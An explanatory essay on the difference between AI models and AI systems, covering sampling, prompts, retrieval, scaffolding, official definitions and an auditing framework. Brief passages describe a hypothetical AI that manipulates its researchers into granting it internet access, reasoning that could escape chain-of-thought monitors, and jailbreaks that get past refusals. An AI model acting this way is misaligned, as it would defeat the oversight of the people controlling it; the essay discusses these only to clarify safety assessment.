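# AI systems defined as models combined with other components

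## What is the difference between an AI model and an AI system?

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the text that comes next. An AI system is one or more models plus the other parts people need to use them, such as standing instructions, search tools, filters and a window to type in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science, illustrates the difference with GPT-5 and ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

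Product names are a poor guide to whether something is a model or a system. OpenAI's documentation describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a second model for deeper reasoning, and a router that sends each request to one or the other. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the GPT family, describes this blurring of the word "model" as deliberate. In August 2025, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts published a blog post whose title calls GPT-5 a compound AI system, "not simply" a model.

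In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower definition for today's neural networks, in which a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The wording of official definitions varies, but this definition is precise enough to show how the parts fit together.

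### The model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes a result to the next. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights make up most of the trained parameters. The network's architecture determines the number of layers, what connects to what, and which calculation happens at each point. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for the current prediction.

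During training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Using the trained model is called inference, which ordinarily doesn't change the weights.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. What comes out is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, …, xₜ for the tokens so far, the model computes

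p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

and that is all it computes. Suppose the input is "17 × 24 =". The output is a long list in which "408" might have a probability of 0.80, "398" of 0.06 and "418" of 0.05, with thousands of other tokens sharing the remainder. (The numbers are invented.) This list is not yet an answer, because some other piece of software still has to pick a token from it.

The sampling rule uses the model's probabilities to pick one token. A rule that always takes the most likely token will give 408 every time, while a rule that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will give a wrong answer about one time in five. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a more limited random draw. The company's software considers only the most likely tokens, stopping when their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99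 or 0.999, and ignores the rest to avoid nonsense. The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the reply builds up one token at a time.

A stored model is a file of numbers together with instructions for using them. It does nothing until something supplies a text to continue and a rule for choosing tokens. Even the simplest test of a language model includes both.

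### The parts around it

Take an online shoe shop with a chatbot, and a customer who types "Can I still return my boots?"

The interface passes what the customer types into the system as text and later displays the reply. (When the user is another program, the interface is usually an API, a channel through which the program sends and receives text.) A content filter may first check the message and either let it through or block it. A second filter can check the reply before the customer sees it.

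The system puts a system prompt in front of the question and passes both to the model as a single text. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which are to be polite, discuss only orders and returns, and never promise a refund. With these instructions in its input, the model outputs a different set of probabilities than it would for the question alone.

The model's weights are unlikely to contain the shop's returns policy, and certainly don't contain a version from last week. The system therefore searches a retrieval database for the documents most relevant to the question and adds them to the text that the model will continue. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation.

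The policy might allow thirty days, in which case the system also needs a tool to look up the date of purchase. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, contains a very simple example of tool use. The researchers' system prompt told Qwen3 models to output only the word "CALCULATOR", a colon and an arithmetic expression. The software running the model recognised that pattern, did the calculation and used the result as the answer. The model only produced text, which other software treated as a command. The shop's order lookup could work in the same way, taking an order number and returning the date of purchase.

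If the customer now wants to return the boots and order the next size up, a single reply is not enough. The system needs scaffolding, which is software that runs the model repeatedly to work towards a goal. Given a goal, the scaffolding gets a plan from the model, carries out the first step with a tool, adds the result to the text given to the model, and runs the model again for the next step. A system built this way, with tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, is an AI agent.

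Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe these additional components as ones that manipulate data "in ways not learned by the model". Fine-tuning is different because it trains the model further on additional examples, which changes its weights. The shop still has the same model if it deletes its system prompt, but it has a new one if it fine-tunes the model on ten thousand old customer conversations. Developers use both fine-tuning and added components to keep a product current after release. Bengio and colleagues mention continual fine-tuning alongside access to databases of recent facts.

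### One model in three systems

The idea that the system deserves more of the attention is a few years old. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, wrote that the best results in AI increasingly came from systems with several components. Potts, a co-author, gave a webinar that November whose title, in his list of *Selected talks*, describes compound systems as "the future of AI". A simple example, inspired by a lecture by Potts, compares three systems that use the same model to answer the same arithmetic questions. The first system's prompt requires an immediate answer. The second system's prompt calls for step-by-step working before the answer. The third system uses the step-by-step prompt and adds a calculator.

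Researchers have since measured something close to each of these.

Models can multiply small numbers without writing out their working, but they fail abruptly as the numbers get longer. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, while even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones.

Written working helps a model because each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so the text serves as scratch paper. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 multiplication problems involving numbers of up to 15 significant digits. They varied only the model's reasoning setting, which controls how much working it produces. GPT-5 got 14.2% of the problems exactly right on the minimal setting,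 using about 21 tokens per problem, and 97.8% on the maximal setting, using about 8,749. The researchers forbade calculators but could not see inside OpenAI's service to rule out hidden tool use, so they treat such scores as an upper bound.

The best evidence for the third system comes from addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers of one to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. Every model without a tool became markedly less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed much more accurate because it usually wrote and ran a short Python script to do the addition. Its remaining mistakes occurred when the model failed to call the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

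A system can therefore include a calculator and not use it. In the calculator experiment above, a model from Google's Gemma 3 family never called the calculator under the system prompt written for Qwen3. With the same weights and calculator but a different prompt, it called the calculator in 12.2% of its outputs, before any further training.

### Which result is the model's?

Even an immediate answer, given without written reasoning, comes from a system with a few parts, because it depends on a prompt that demands it and on a sampling rule. It seems to involve the least help, which makes it an obvious candidate for measuring the model itself, and some researchers do want to measure it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests of immediate answers on 43 benchmarks, for a safety reason. If models can reason at length without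 writing anything down, people who monitor the written reasoning could miss dangerous planning.

It would also be strange not to credit the model with the step-by-step result, because the same weights produced every line of the working. The calculator case is less clear. Python did the addition, so crediting the model with the sum seems generous, but the model wrote the script and caused the remaining errors.

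Another option is to define the model's ability as the best score that any system built on it can reach. Published benchmark results often come close to this, since developers work hard to find good prompts and settings. But somebody has to decide which systems count. Excluding calculators from a mathematics benchmark, as is typical, is a reasonable choice by the people who run it, but it isn't a property of the weights. The best known score can also rise when somebody finds a better prompt, even though the model hasn't changed.

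Models differ enormously, but which one is better at multiplication depends on how each is set up. In tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 got 97.8% of the multiplications right on the maximal setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42.2%. On the minimal setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with 20.6% to GPT-5's 14.2%. Part of that reversal may come from another difference in setup, since Gemini's minimum still let it use about 100 tokens per problem, roughly five times as many as GPT-5.

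A score is best attributed to a system. The model limits what the systems built on it can do, and a single score shows how one of those systems performed.

### Why this matters for safety assessment

A safety assessor faces the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help with a dangerous request. The refusal might come from the model's weights, a line in the system prompt, or a filter that blocked the message before the model received it. If it came from the prompt or the filter, another company's product built on the same model could fail to refuse. A test result describes one configuration, meaning the particular set of components and settings around the model, so a report of that result is incomplete unless it includes the configuration.

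Configurations also change after release, sometimes within days. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut long waits. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model weights stayed the same.

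The system prompt line is the most instructive of the three for an assessor, because Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no decline. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed that this line caused a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Some changes are unintended. In August and September 2025, a fault in the software and servers that run Claude sent some requests to the wrong machines, including 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third, in the code that selects tokens, could drop the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting.

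Both episodes concerned the quality of answers rather than dangerous behaviour. But prompts, reasoning settings and token selection can also affect what a system refuses and how far it gets with a harmful task. An assessor who finished testing Claude Code on March 3, 2026 would have had results for a configuration that Anthropic replaced the next day. Tests of the same models through Anthropic's API would not have detected any of the three changes, because none of them affected the API.

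## How do international reports and standards define an AI system?

Official definitions of an AI system either list its parts, which are one or more models and some other components, or describe its function, which is to turn inputs into outputs that affect the world. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines systems by their parts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines them by their function, and many governments and standards bodies have borrowed its wording.

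A safety assessor can use a definition by parts as a checklist of what to record alongside a test result. A definition by function is more useful to a regulator deciding which products a rule covers, but it doesn't show where one system ends and the next begins.

### Three editions of the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the countries at the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. All three distinguish models from systems, but they word the distinction differently.

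| Edition | Model | System |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | The "raw, mathematical essence" that is often the "engine" of an application | An "ensemble of several components", at least one of them a model, meant to be useful to people |
| First, January 2025 | A computer program, often using machine learning, that processes inputs and generates outputs | An "integrated setup" of models and other components that produces "an application that users can interact with" |
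| Second, February 2026 | A computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks and "may form the core of larger AI systems" | An "integrated combination" of models and other components "to support practical deployment and operation" |

The engine metaphor comes from the introduction to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), where GPT-4 is the engine and the ChatGPT app is the system. That edition's glossary has no entry for "model" or "system". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) repeats the metaphor almost word for word and adds the formal definitions shown in the table's second row, which appear in a box headed "Key Definitions". The third row comes from the 2026 edition's glossary.

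Bengio and colleagues also divide development into six stages. Developers first collect data, pre-train a model on it, and refine the model with further training. In the fourth stage, system integration, they combine one or more models with other components to make a system ready for use. Deployment and monitoring follow. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages, so the company that trained a model may have had no part in building the system that contains it.

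In this account, the other components make the model operational and make the resulting system more capable, more useful or safer. The wording implies that a model isn't operational on its own.

The boundary between a model and a system is harder to see when a company releases a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish deploying a system from releasing a model, and they count API-only access as a release. But an API is an interface, which is one of the components that turn a model into a system. A customer who pays for API access to "the model" is therefore using a small system, with at least an interface and a rule for choosing tokens. If the customer builds a chatbot on top of it, the chatbot is a larger system that contains the small one.

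### Does a system need users?

ChatGPT and the shoe shop's chatbot easily meet the 2025 requirement of an application "that users can interact with", but other systems don't. For example, an agent might watch a company's servers overnight and write and install a fix when something breaks, without anyone talking to it. Bengio's 2025 edition still describes AI agents as general-purpose AI systems that pursue goals with little or no human oversight. The less oversight an agent has, the worse it fits that edition's own definition of a system.

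If the definition's references to users and interaction were read broadly enough to cover the agent, they would exclude almost nothing, and it would be simpler to leave them out. For example, the engineer who set the agent up could count as a user, and reading its log in the morning could count as interacting with it.

Systems that companies deploy internally raise a similar problem. An in-house chatbot has staff who use it, but programs that use a model to write training data for the next model, or to screen another model's outputs for signs of misbehaviour, may have no users in the ordinary sense. Bengio and colleagues identify internally deployed systems as a gap in public knowledge because people outside the companies neither use nor understand them. The definition may be weakest for these systems, which outsiders know least about.

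The 2026 wording is better because it replaces the mention of users with "practical deployment and operation". The glossary does describe deployment as making a system available to users in real-world settings, but "operation" still covers an agent that runs overnight or a program that writes training data.

Neither wording clearly covers the set-up an evaluator uses to test a model, which might consist of the model, a prompt, a sampling rule, a calculator and a script that marks the answers. This set-up isn't an application for users, and nobody has deployed it, but every benchmark score comes from one like it. A definition used for reporting test results should refer only to the parts that someone combined with the model to run it, whatever the purpose.

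### What makes a system general-purpose?

The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, so its scope depends on which models and systems count as general-purpose. All three editions base generality on performing many kinds of task, but they treat systems differently.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* defines a model as general-purpose if it can do many different kinds of task, either as it stands or after somebody adapts it. It defines a system as general-purpose if it is based on a general-purpose model or on a specialised model derived from one. Bengio's 2025 edition defines a general-purpose system as one based on a general-purpose model. This still covers systems that use derived models, because the 2025 edition considers a general-purpose model to be general-purpose even after it has been adapted mainly to narrower tasks.

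If a hospital fine-tunes a general-purpose model to do nothing but summarise X-ray reports and builds a tool around it, the tool is a general-purpose system containing a specialised model under the 2024 rules, while both the tool and its model are general-purpose under the 2025 rules. The tool is within scope either way, so the change mostly affects how the model is classified.

It also follows that the shoe shop's chatbot is a general-purpose AI system, even though its system prompt restricts it to orders and returns. This classification makes sense for a report about risk, though it seems odd as a description of the product. The restriction is a few lines of text, and the model can still write software or discuss chemistry if a customer gets past them.

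The 2026 glossary doesn't include this rule about what a system is built on. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI there as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, as opposed to ones specialised for a single function or domain. Read literally, this definition excludes the shoe shop's chatbot, unless the chatbot can also perform other tasks, such as writing a Python script.

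The 2025 rules are also somewhat circular. In Bengio's 2025 edition, "adapting" a model covers fine-tuning it, prompting it in specific ways and integrating it into a broader system. Deciding whether a model is general-purpose may therefore require looking at the systems people could build with it, even though whether a system is general-purpose depends on its model.

This isn't a vicious circle, because we can observe whether the resulting systems perform many tasks. But it makes a model's generality depend partly on components outside the model. For example, a small model might only be able to read a request and name the right specialist program to handle it. If somebody connects it to a hundred specialist programs, the combination performs a wide variety of tasks. Under a literal reading of the 2025 rules, somebody has then adapted the small model to a wide variety of tasks, so it is a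 general-purpose model, though hardly anyone would want to call it one. The rule works in practice because the models people have in mind, such as GPT-4o, can do many things with very little added.

### Where the wording slips

The editions don't always keep to their own definitions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* presents GPT-4 as an example of a model in its introduction and as an example of a closed-source system a few pages later. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5 under "language systems" and later use it to illustrate what a model is. They define an AI agent as a system in the glossary, but a caption describes an agent as a model configured to plan and use tools.

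They also introduce general-purpose AI systems as "software programmes that learn patterns from large amounts of data". This describes a model reasonably well, or at least what happens to a model in training, but it describes ChatGPT poorly because ChatGPT also includes a chat window and a connection to the web, which don't need to learn from data.

The definition of scaffolding has also changed. The 2024 glossary defines it as additional software that processes a model's inputs and outputs, which makes it part of the system. The 2025 glossary defines it as additional software "built around an AI system", which puts it outside. The 2026 entry covers software that helps "AI models and systems", without specifying whether that software is part of the system. If scaffolding is outside the system, a test of the system doesn't have to include it, even though it may determine whether a model can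 complete a long task.

These are probably slips, which are hard to avoid when dozens of people write about a field with loose vocabulary. They matter mainly when somebody relies on a particular sentence. For example, "AI systems can now do X" might describe a bare model with a simple prompt or a product with a dozen tools, and readers can't tell which from the word "systems".

The glossaries are more consistent about which properties belong to systems and which belong to models. In both full editions, safety, security, reliability and robustness are properties of an AI system. Interpretability, meaning how well people can understand the inner workings, is a property of a model, as are weights and parameters. Under these definitions, a finding that a model is "safe" is incomplete until somebody specifies the system.

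### The OECD's definition by function

The OECD's member countries started work on a definition in 2018. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, they decided from the outset to define an "AI system" rather than "AI", because a system is more tangible and easier to make policy about. They adopted a definition in 2019, as part of a recommendation on AI. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that humans set.

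The OECD Council revised its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023 to keep it technically accurate in light of developments such as generative AI, according to the history attached to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. An AI system is now defined as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems vary in their autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment".

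Both changes respond to newer systems. The OECD added "content" to cover programs that write text or make images, which "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" described awkwardly. It allowed objectives to be implicit because nobody writes down a language model's objectives in full. It gives the example of a model that learns to imitate human writing, where the engineers may not know what objectives the training data contains. The OECD still maintains that a human always originates the process.

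Adaptiveness means that a system continues to change in use, as when a speech recogniser adjusts to its owner's voice. The OECD says this makes safety much harder to establish. Later adaptation can invalidate a test done at deployment, so assurance would have to cover every future version of the system under every possible stream of future data. Automated testing during adaptation might help, but only to some extent.

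Engineers normally use "inference" for running a finished model, but the OECD's "infers" also covers the building phase, in which training produces a model from data. On this reading, an AI system does learn, and the Safety Report's phrase about programs that learn patterns looks less like a mistake. The OECD's "system" then also includes part of its own construction, which the Safety Report's list of components leaves out.

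### Comparing the two approaches

The OECD's definition doesn't mention models, interfaces or any other part. The *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (OECD, March 2024) adds that developers typically build a system by combining one or more models, and that a model is a "core component" of the system that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. But the memorandum is commentary, and the definition itself can apply to something whose parts nobody has identified.

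The OECD's definition does not depend on a system's parts, which is an advantage when the technology changes. It includes systems that run on rules and logic written by people, such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Deep Blue's engineers supplied the rules of chess, and its good moves came largely from searching through possible continuations. A definition by parts can also include Deep Blue, but only after someone decides which part is "the model".

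The disadvantage shows when one system contains another. Suppose the shoe shop's content filter is itself a small trained program that receives a message, infers whether the message is acceptable, and outputs a decision that determines what happens in the chat. The filter meets the OECD's definition by itself. The chatbot that contains the filter also meets it, and perhaps the shop's entire website does. The definition provides no basis for choosing one of these as the system over the others.

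The word "system" can refer to a chatbot's filter or to the whole chatbot. A regulator can work with this ambiguity by looking at whatever the company sells, but an assessor who reports that "the system refused" needs to specify which one is meant. Defining a system by its parts at least prompts the assessor to list the filter and the language model separately.

Other official definitions fall between these two or are broader than both. A review of official and academic terminology by Sun and colleagues quotes a 2022 UNESCO text that describes AI systems as information-processing technologies that integrate models and algorithms, which covers some parts as well as a function. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, covered any software, hardware, tool or other application that operates "in whole or in part using AI". This definition suits a government that wants to count everything, but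 it is not much use for narrower purposes, since it would include a payroll program with an AI search box.

### How "model" changed its meaning

The OECD's idea of a system has been fairly stable since 2019, but its idea of a model has changed almost completely. Sun and colleagues trace the original idea to the third edition (2009) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It describes agents that perceive their surroundings through sensors and act on them through actuators, such as a robot's wheels. Some also have a model, which is their knowledge of how the world works.

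An agent needs a model of this kind because it can't observe everything. For example, food goes off inside a closed fridge, and an agent with a suitable model can predict this without opening the door. The model predicts what will happen, or what would happen if the agent took a certain action, and another part of the agent decides what to do.

In 2019, the OECD's expert group adapted the textbook's picture. It described an AI system as having sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" that turns what the sensors detect into instructions for the actuators. It defined a model as an "actionable representation" of all or part of the system's environment. The group called the model the core of the system, but it kept the textbook's distinction between representing the world and choosing what to do.

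Sun and colleagues find several problems in the 2019 scheme. A program that calculates credit scores has no actuator, so on a strict reading it isn't an AI system. The expert group allowed humans to serve as sensors and actuators, which makes the bank employee who approves the loan a component of the system. If a self-driving car consists of a radar, an engine and a logical mapping between them, the description leaves out the computer that carries out the mapping. Russell and Norvig had avoided this last problem by distinguishing the abstract mapping from the program that implements it on a physical machine.

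The OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems merged the operational logic and the model into a single "AI model", saying it did so for simplicity. Its diagram put the AI model where the operational logic had been and connected the system's inputs and outputs directly to it. The text still defined a model as a representation of the environment, but it also described models as interacting with environments, which Sun and colleagues reject. In their example of a game-playing program, the model produces a probability for each possible move, and the rest of the system makes the move.

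The distinction between an AI model and an AI system has practical effects. A recommendation model estimates what a user will like. The recommendation system also collects live data about the user and applies business rules, such as giving paid promotions more prominence. If a diagram of the system shows only inputs passing through the model to become outputs, it leaves out those rules, and a person studying why the system recommends certain products could easily blame the wrong part.

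By 2024, the model had become the core component that makes inferences. Sun and colleagues count five senses of "model" in the explanatory memorandum, including the older sense of a representation. They attribute the expansion to model-free reinforcement learning, which the older definition couldn't accommodate. In this type of AI, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation without building a representation of how its environment works, so it has no model in the 2019 sense. The OECD broadened the term to include the learned rule for choosing actions, which would have counted as operational logic under the 2019 text.

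The new meaning matches how people talk. Everyone in the field calls GPT-5 a "model", and hardly anyone who uses the word is thinking of something it represents. Sun and colleagues explain the usage as inherited from earlier research. Neural networks began in 1943 as a model of neurons in the brain, and the transformer came out of research on modelling language. After its initial training, GPT-3 was still a model of the text it had learned from. Fine-tuning then made its output less like that text, for instance by making it less offensive, but nobody thought this made GPT-3 less of a model.

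The OECD's definitions of "AI system" and "AI model" now overlap a great deal. A system infers from inputs how to generate outputs, and a model makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. The remaining differences are that a model is a component of something and that a system's outputs can influence an environment. Sun and colleagues base their own definitions on these differences. The OECD acknowledges that people interpret "model" differently and takes no position on who is liable when a system causes harm, so it needed a sharp distinction less than the lawmakers who borrowed its wording.

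### How the wording spread

ISO/IEC 22989 is the 2022 international standard for AI terminology. Sun and colleagues report that it describes an AI system as "an engineered system" and defines "AI" and "model" separately, with no single entry for "AI model". It defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something. This definition comes from older ISO standards that weren't about AI, and it is broad enough to include a scale model of a bridge. Elsewhere, the standard describes AI systems as containing a model that they use to produce predictions. It also refers to the OECD's 2019 work when it sets out the stages of a system's life.

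The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the definition of an AI system in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the OECD's 2019 wording and the ISO standard. The OECD's 2024 memorandum quoted the ISO definition of a model. The OECD had also revised its definition of an AI system partly to align with the EU's draft, and the final EU AI Act uses wording very close to the OECD's. Because few of these bodies arrived at their wording independently, the similarity between their definitions is weak evidence that the wording is right.

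To find these connections, Sun and colleagues conducted two reviews. For the first, they searched three databases for academic papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They found 896 papers and included 37. For the second, they went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, concentrating on the EU, the United States and China.

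The two reviews found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models and related terms. Many of the model definitions described a model only through its relationship to a system, or covered only a subtype, such as general-purpose AI models, without explaining what a model is. If a system is defined as one or more models plus other components, any vagueness about what a model is carries over to the definition of a system.

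The counts are rough. Some definitions appear in both reviews and are counted twice, and many others copy or paraphrase earlier ones. Documents often discuss models and systems without formally defining either, so the researchers had to judge which passages qualified. They usually worked from previews and excerpts of paywalled material, such as ISO's standards. The ratio of roughly two to one is better evidence of where policymakers have focused than of how many distinct ideas exist.

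The academic search included only work in English, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their material is mostly European in outlook, with the EU and OECD members well represented. A native Mandarin speaker translated the Chinese policy documents, but sources in other languages could divide up the subject quite differently. The selection could also have influenced the finding that most official definitions descend from the OECD, because documents from OECD countries are likely to show the OECD's influence. The evidence for individual links is stronger than the evidence for the overall pattern. For instance, NIST acknowledges in a note that it drew on the OECD.

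The reviewed definitions that relate models to systems place the model inside the system, as its core or as a tool that the system uses. They give much less guidance on a model with nothing added to it. Under the Safety Report's definitions, such a model isn't a system, because a system needs other components. The OECD's definition doesn't require other components, so anything that runs on a machine and infers outputs from inputs might qualify, however few parts it has.

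## In what sense is a system a generalisation of a model?

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system as "a slight generalization" of an AI model, and counts a model with nothing added to it as a system. The paper comes from Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests advanced AI for dangerous capabilities, and focuses on catastrophic risk. It starts with AI's effects on the world and works backwards through their causes, looking for points an auditor could check. It uses the term "AI system" for the thing that has those effects.

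On the generalisation view, held by Sharkey and colleagues, systems are a generalisation of models as rectangles are a generalisation of squares. A square is a rectangle whose sides are equal, so anything true of all rectangles is true of squares. Similarly, a model is a system that contains only weights and an architecture. On the component view, found in the work of Sun and colleagues and in the EU AI Act, a model is an essential part of a system, as an engine is of a car, but isn't a system by itself.

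### Weights, architecture and system parameters

Sharkey and colleagues call the additions "system parameters" and discuss two main types. One is text that comes before the user's input, such as a system prompt, a few worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. They include scaffolding here too, because it often feeds the output of one model into another, with a different prompt for each. The other is a retrieval database.

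The components added to a model matter to an auditor because they change what the system can do. Suppose a model can't attack a computer network, and an operator pastes the manual for some hacking software into the system prompt. Language models can learn new skills from text in their input (in-context learning), so the system may now be able to attack the network. Putting the manual in a retrieval database could have the same effect. A system that was safe to release may therefore become unsafe even though the model's weights haven't changed.

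The paper explains this in words and diagrams. It also fits into a few lines of notation, which are not the paper's own. Let θ stand for the weights, A for the architecture and P for the set of system parameters. A system is then

S = (θ, A, P)

and its capabilities depend on all three:

C = f(θ, A, P)

If P is the empty set, ∅, what remains is the model:

M = (θ, A, ∅)

Fine-tuning changes θ and a new system prompt changes P. Either can change C, so an auditor who looks only at θ and A leaves out one input, P.

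P needs to include more than prompts and databases. It also needs to include the reasoning setting, which heavily affected GPT-5's multiplication scores, and the sampling rule. Prompts and databases are only the "main" types, and the reason for including them applies equally to any other setting outside the weights and architecture that affects what the system can do.

Describing a system as a model combined with other components works less well when the system has several models. ChatGPT has several sets of weights, and removing everything else would leave a few unconnected models. So although every model may be a system, some systems are not just a single model with other components added.

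### What follows for rules and audits

If models are systems, a rule written for systems also covers models. For example, a law might require developers to test any AI system, before releasing it, for its ability to help people make biological weapons. On the generalisation view, a company that publishes only a model's weights would have to run the tests. It couldn't argue that it released only a component and that whoever builds something with it should do the testing.

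It also follows that a new system prompt makes a new system, which may need a new audit. When Sharkey and colleagues introduce system prompts, they write that a change could alter the capabilities enough to justify another audit. In their recommendations, they make the stronger claim that a system should be audited again when its system parameters, such as retrieval databases, change. Read literally, this would require an audit every time the shoe shop edited its returns policy.

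The milder version is more workable and fits their proposal for training, in which the amount of auditing depends on how much capability a change might add. They warn against judging this by the size of the change, citing a case in which extra training that used only 0.1% to 1% of the original computation drastically improved a model's performance. Prompts are similar. Fifty new pages about boots in the shop's database would probably not affect safety, but a single line telling the chatbot to answer every question in full might affect it a lot.

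Somebody therefore has to guess the effect of a change to decide whether to run the test that would measure it. Running a quick set of automatic tests after every change, and a full audit only when the results move, would avoid most of this guesswork. It would still miss any change in behaviour that the quick tests didn't look for.

Sharkey and colleagues treat control over P, such as the freedom to rewrite a system prompt or swap one retrieval database for another, as something a developer grants when it decides how to deploy a system. A company that sells API access usually lets customers write their own system prompts, so it offers θ and A with an enormous range of possible P, and an audit of its own chatbot covers only one of them.

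### Absolute, reachable and contextual capabilities

"The system can do X" is ambiguous even when everyone agrees on what the system is. A chatbot with no internet connection can't browse the web, but in another sense it can, because it would start browsing as soon as somebody connected it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish these senses using terms based on affordances, which are a system's resources and opportunities for acting on the world.

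| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual capabilities | What the system could do right now, with the affordances it has | Browsing the web, if it has internet access |
| Reachable capabilities | The above, plus what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position | Adding large numbers, if it can find a calculator online |
| Absolute capabilities | What it could do given any affordances at all | Holding a conversation, even while the system sits unused in storage |
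| Propensities | What it tends to do, out of the things it can do | Refusing to write harmful content, which GPT-3.5 usually did |

Suppose GPT-4 can't reliably add two six-digit numbers. The addition is then outside its contextual capabilities. If GPT-4 can browse the web, it can go to a calculator page and enter the numbers, so the addition is within its reachable capabilities. Without web access, the addition is no longer reachable, but it remains an absolute capability because some set of affordances would make it possible.

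The difference between contextual and reachable is small here. The calculator is a click or two away, and if the operator had built one in, the addition would have been contextual from the start. So "right now" has to mean something like "without first obtaining anything else".

Reachable capabilities matter most when a person controls whether a system gets an affordance. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable and dangerous system whose only contact with the outside world is a terminal where researchers type to it. Its contextual capabilities are small because it can only exchange messages. But it might use those messages to manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities could be very large.

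During training, a language model that learns from a fixed collection of text can only output predictions about that text. Its contextual and reachable capabilities stay about the same throughout, while its absolute capabilities may grow enormously. A developer who assumes that risk begins at release would miss this growth.

Absolute capability is the least satisfactory of the three because "any affordances at all" is too broad. It includes access to a stronger AI system, so a weak chatbot that can pass on a question and copy out the reply is absolutely capable of answering anything the stronger system can. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a later Apollo Research report, defines capabilities more narrowly, as what a system can do under ideal conditions, when it is "optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced". But an assessor still has to decide which resources to consider, and two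 assessors with different lists could reasonably disagree about what the same system can do.

Capabilities and propensities also require different evidence. One success in any setting proves that a system has a capability. Establishing a propensity is much harder, because an evaluator has to observe the system across a representative sample of the many possible settings. GPT-3.5's refusals were evidence about its propensities, but jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals, showed that it had always been capable of producing the content it refused to provide.

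### How affordances differ from system parameters

An internet connection is an affordance, while the instructions that tell the model how to use a browser are a system parameter. Adding the connection can't change the system's absolute capabilities, because those already account for every possible affordance. According to Sharkey and colleagues, adding the instructions can change them, because the system then computes a different function from inputs to outputs, even though the model's weights are the same.

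This scheme classes filters under affordances, along with other guardrails that limit what a system has the opportunity to do. The shoe shop's content filter therefore does not change the chatbot's absolute capabilities. This seems right for safety purposes, because a customer who gets past the filter reaches the same chatbot as they would without it.

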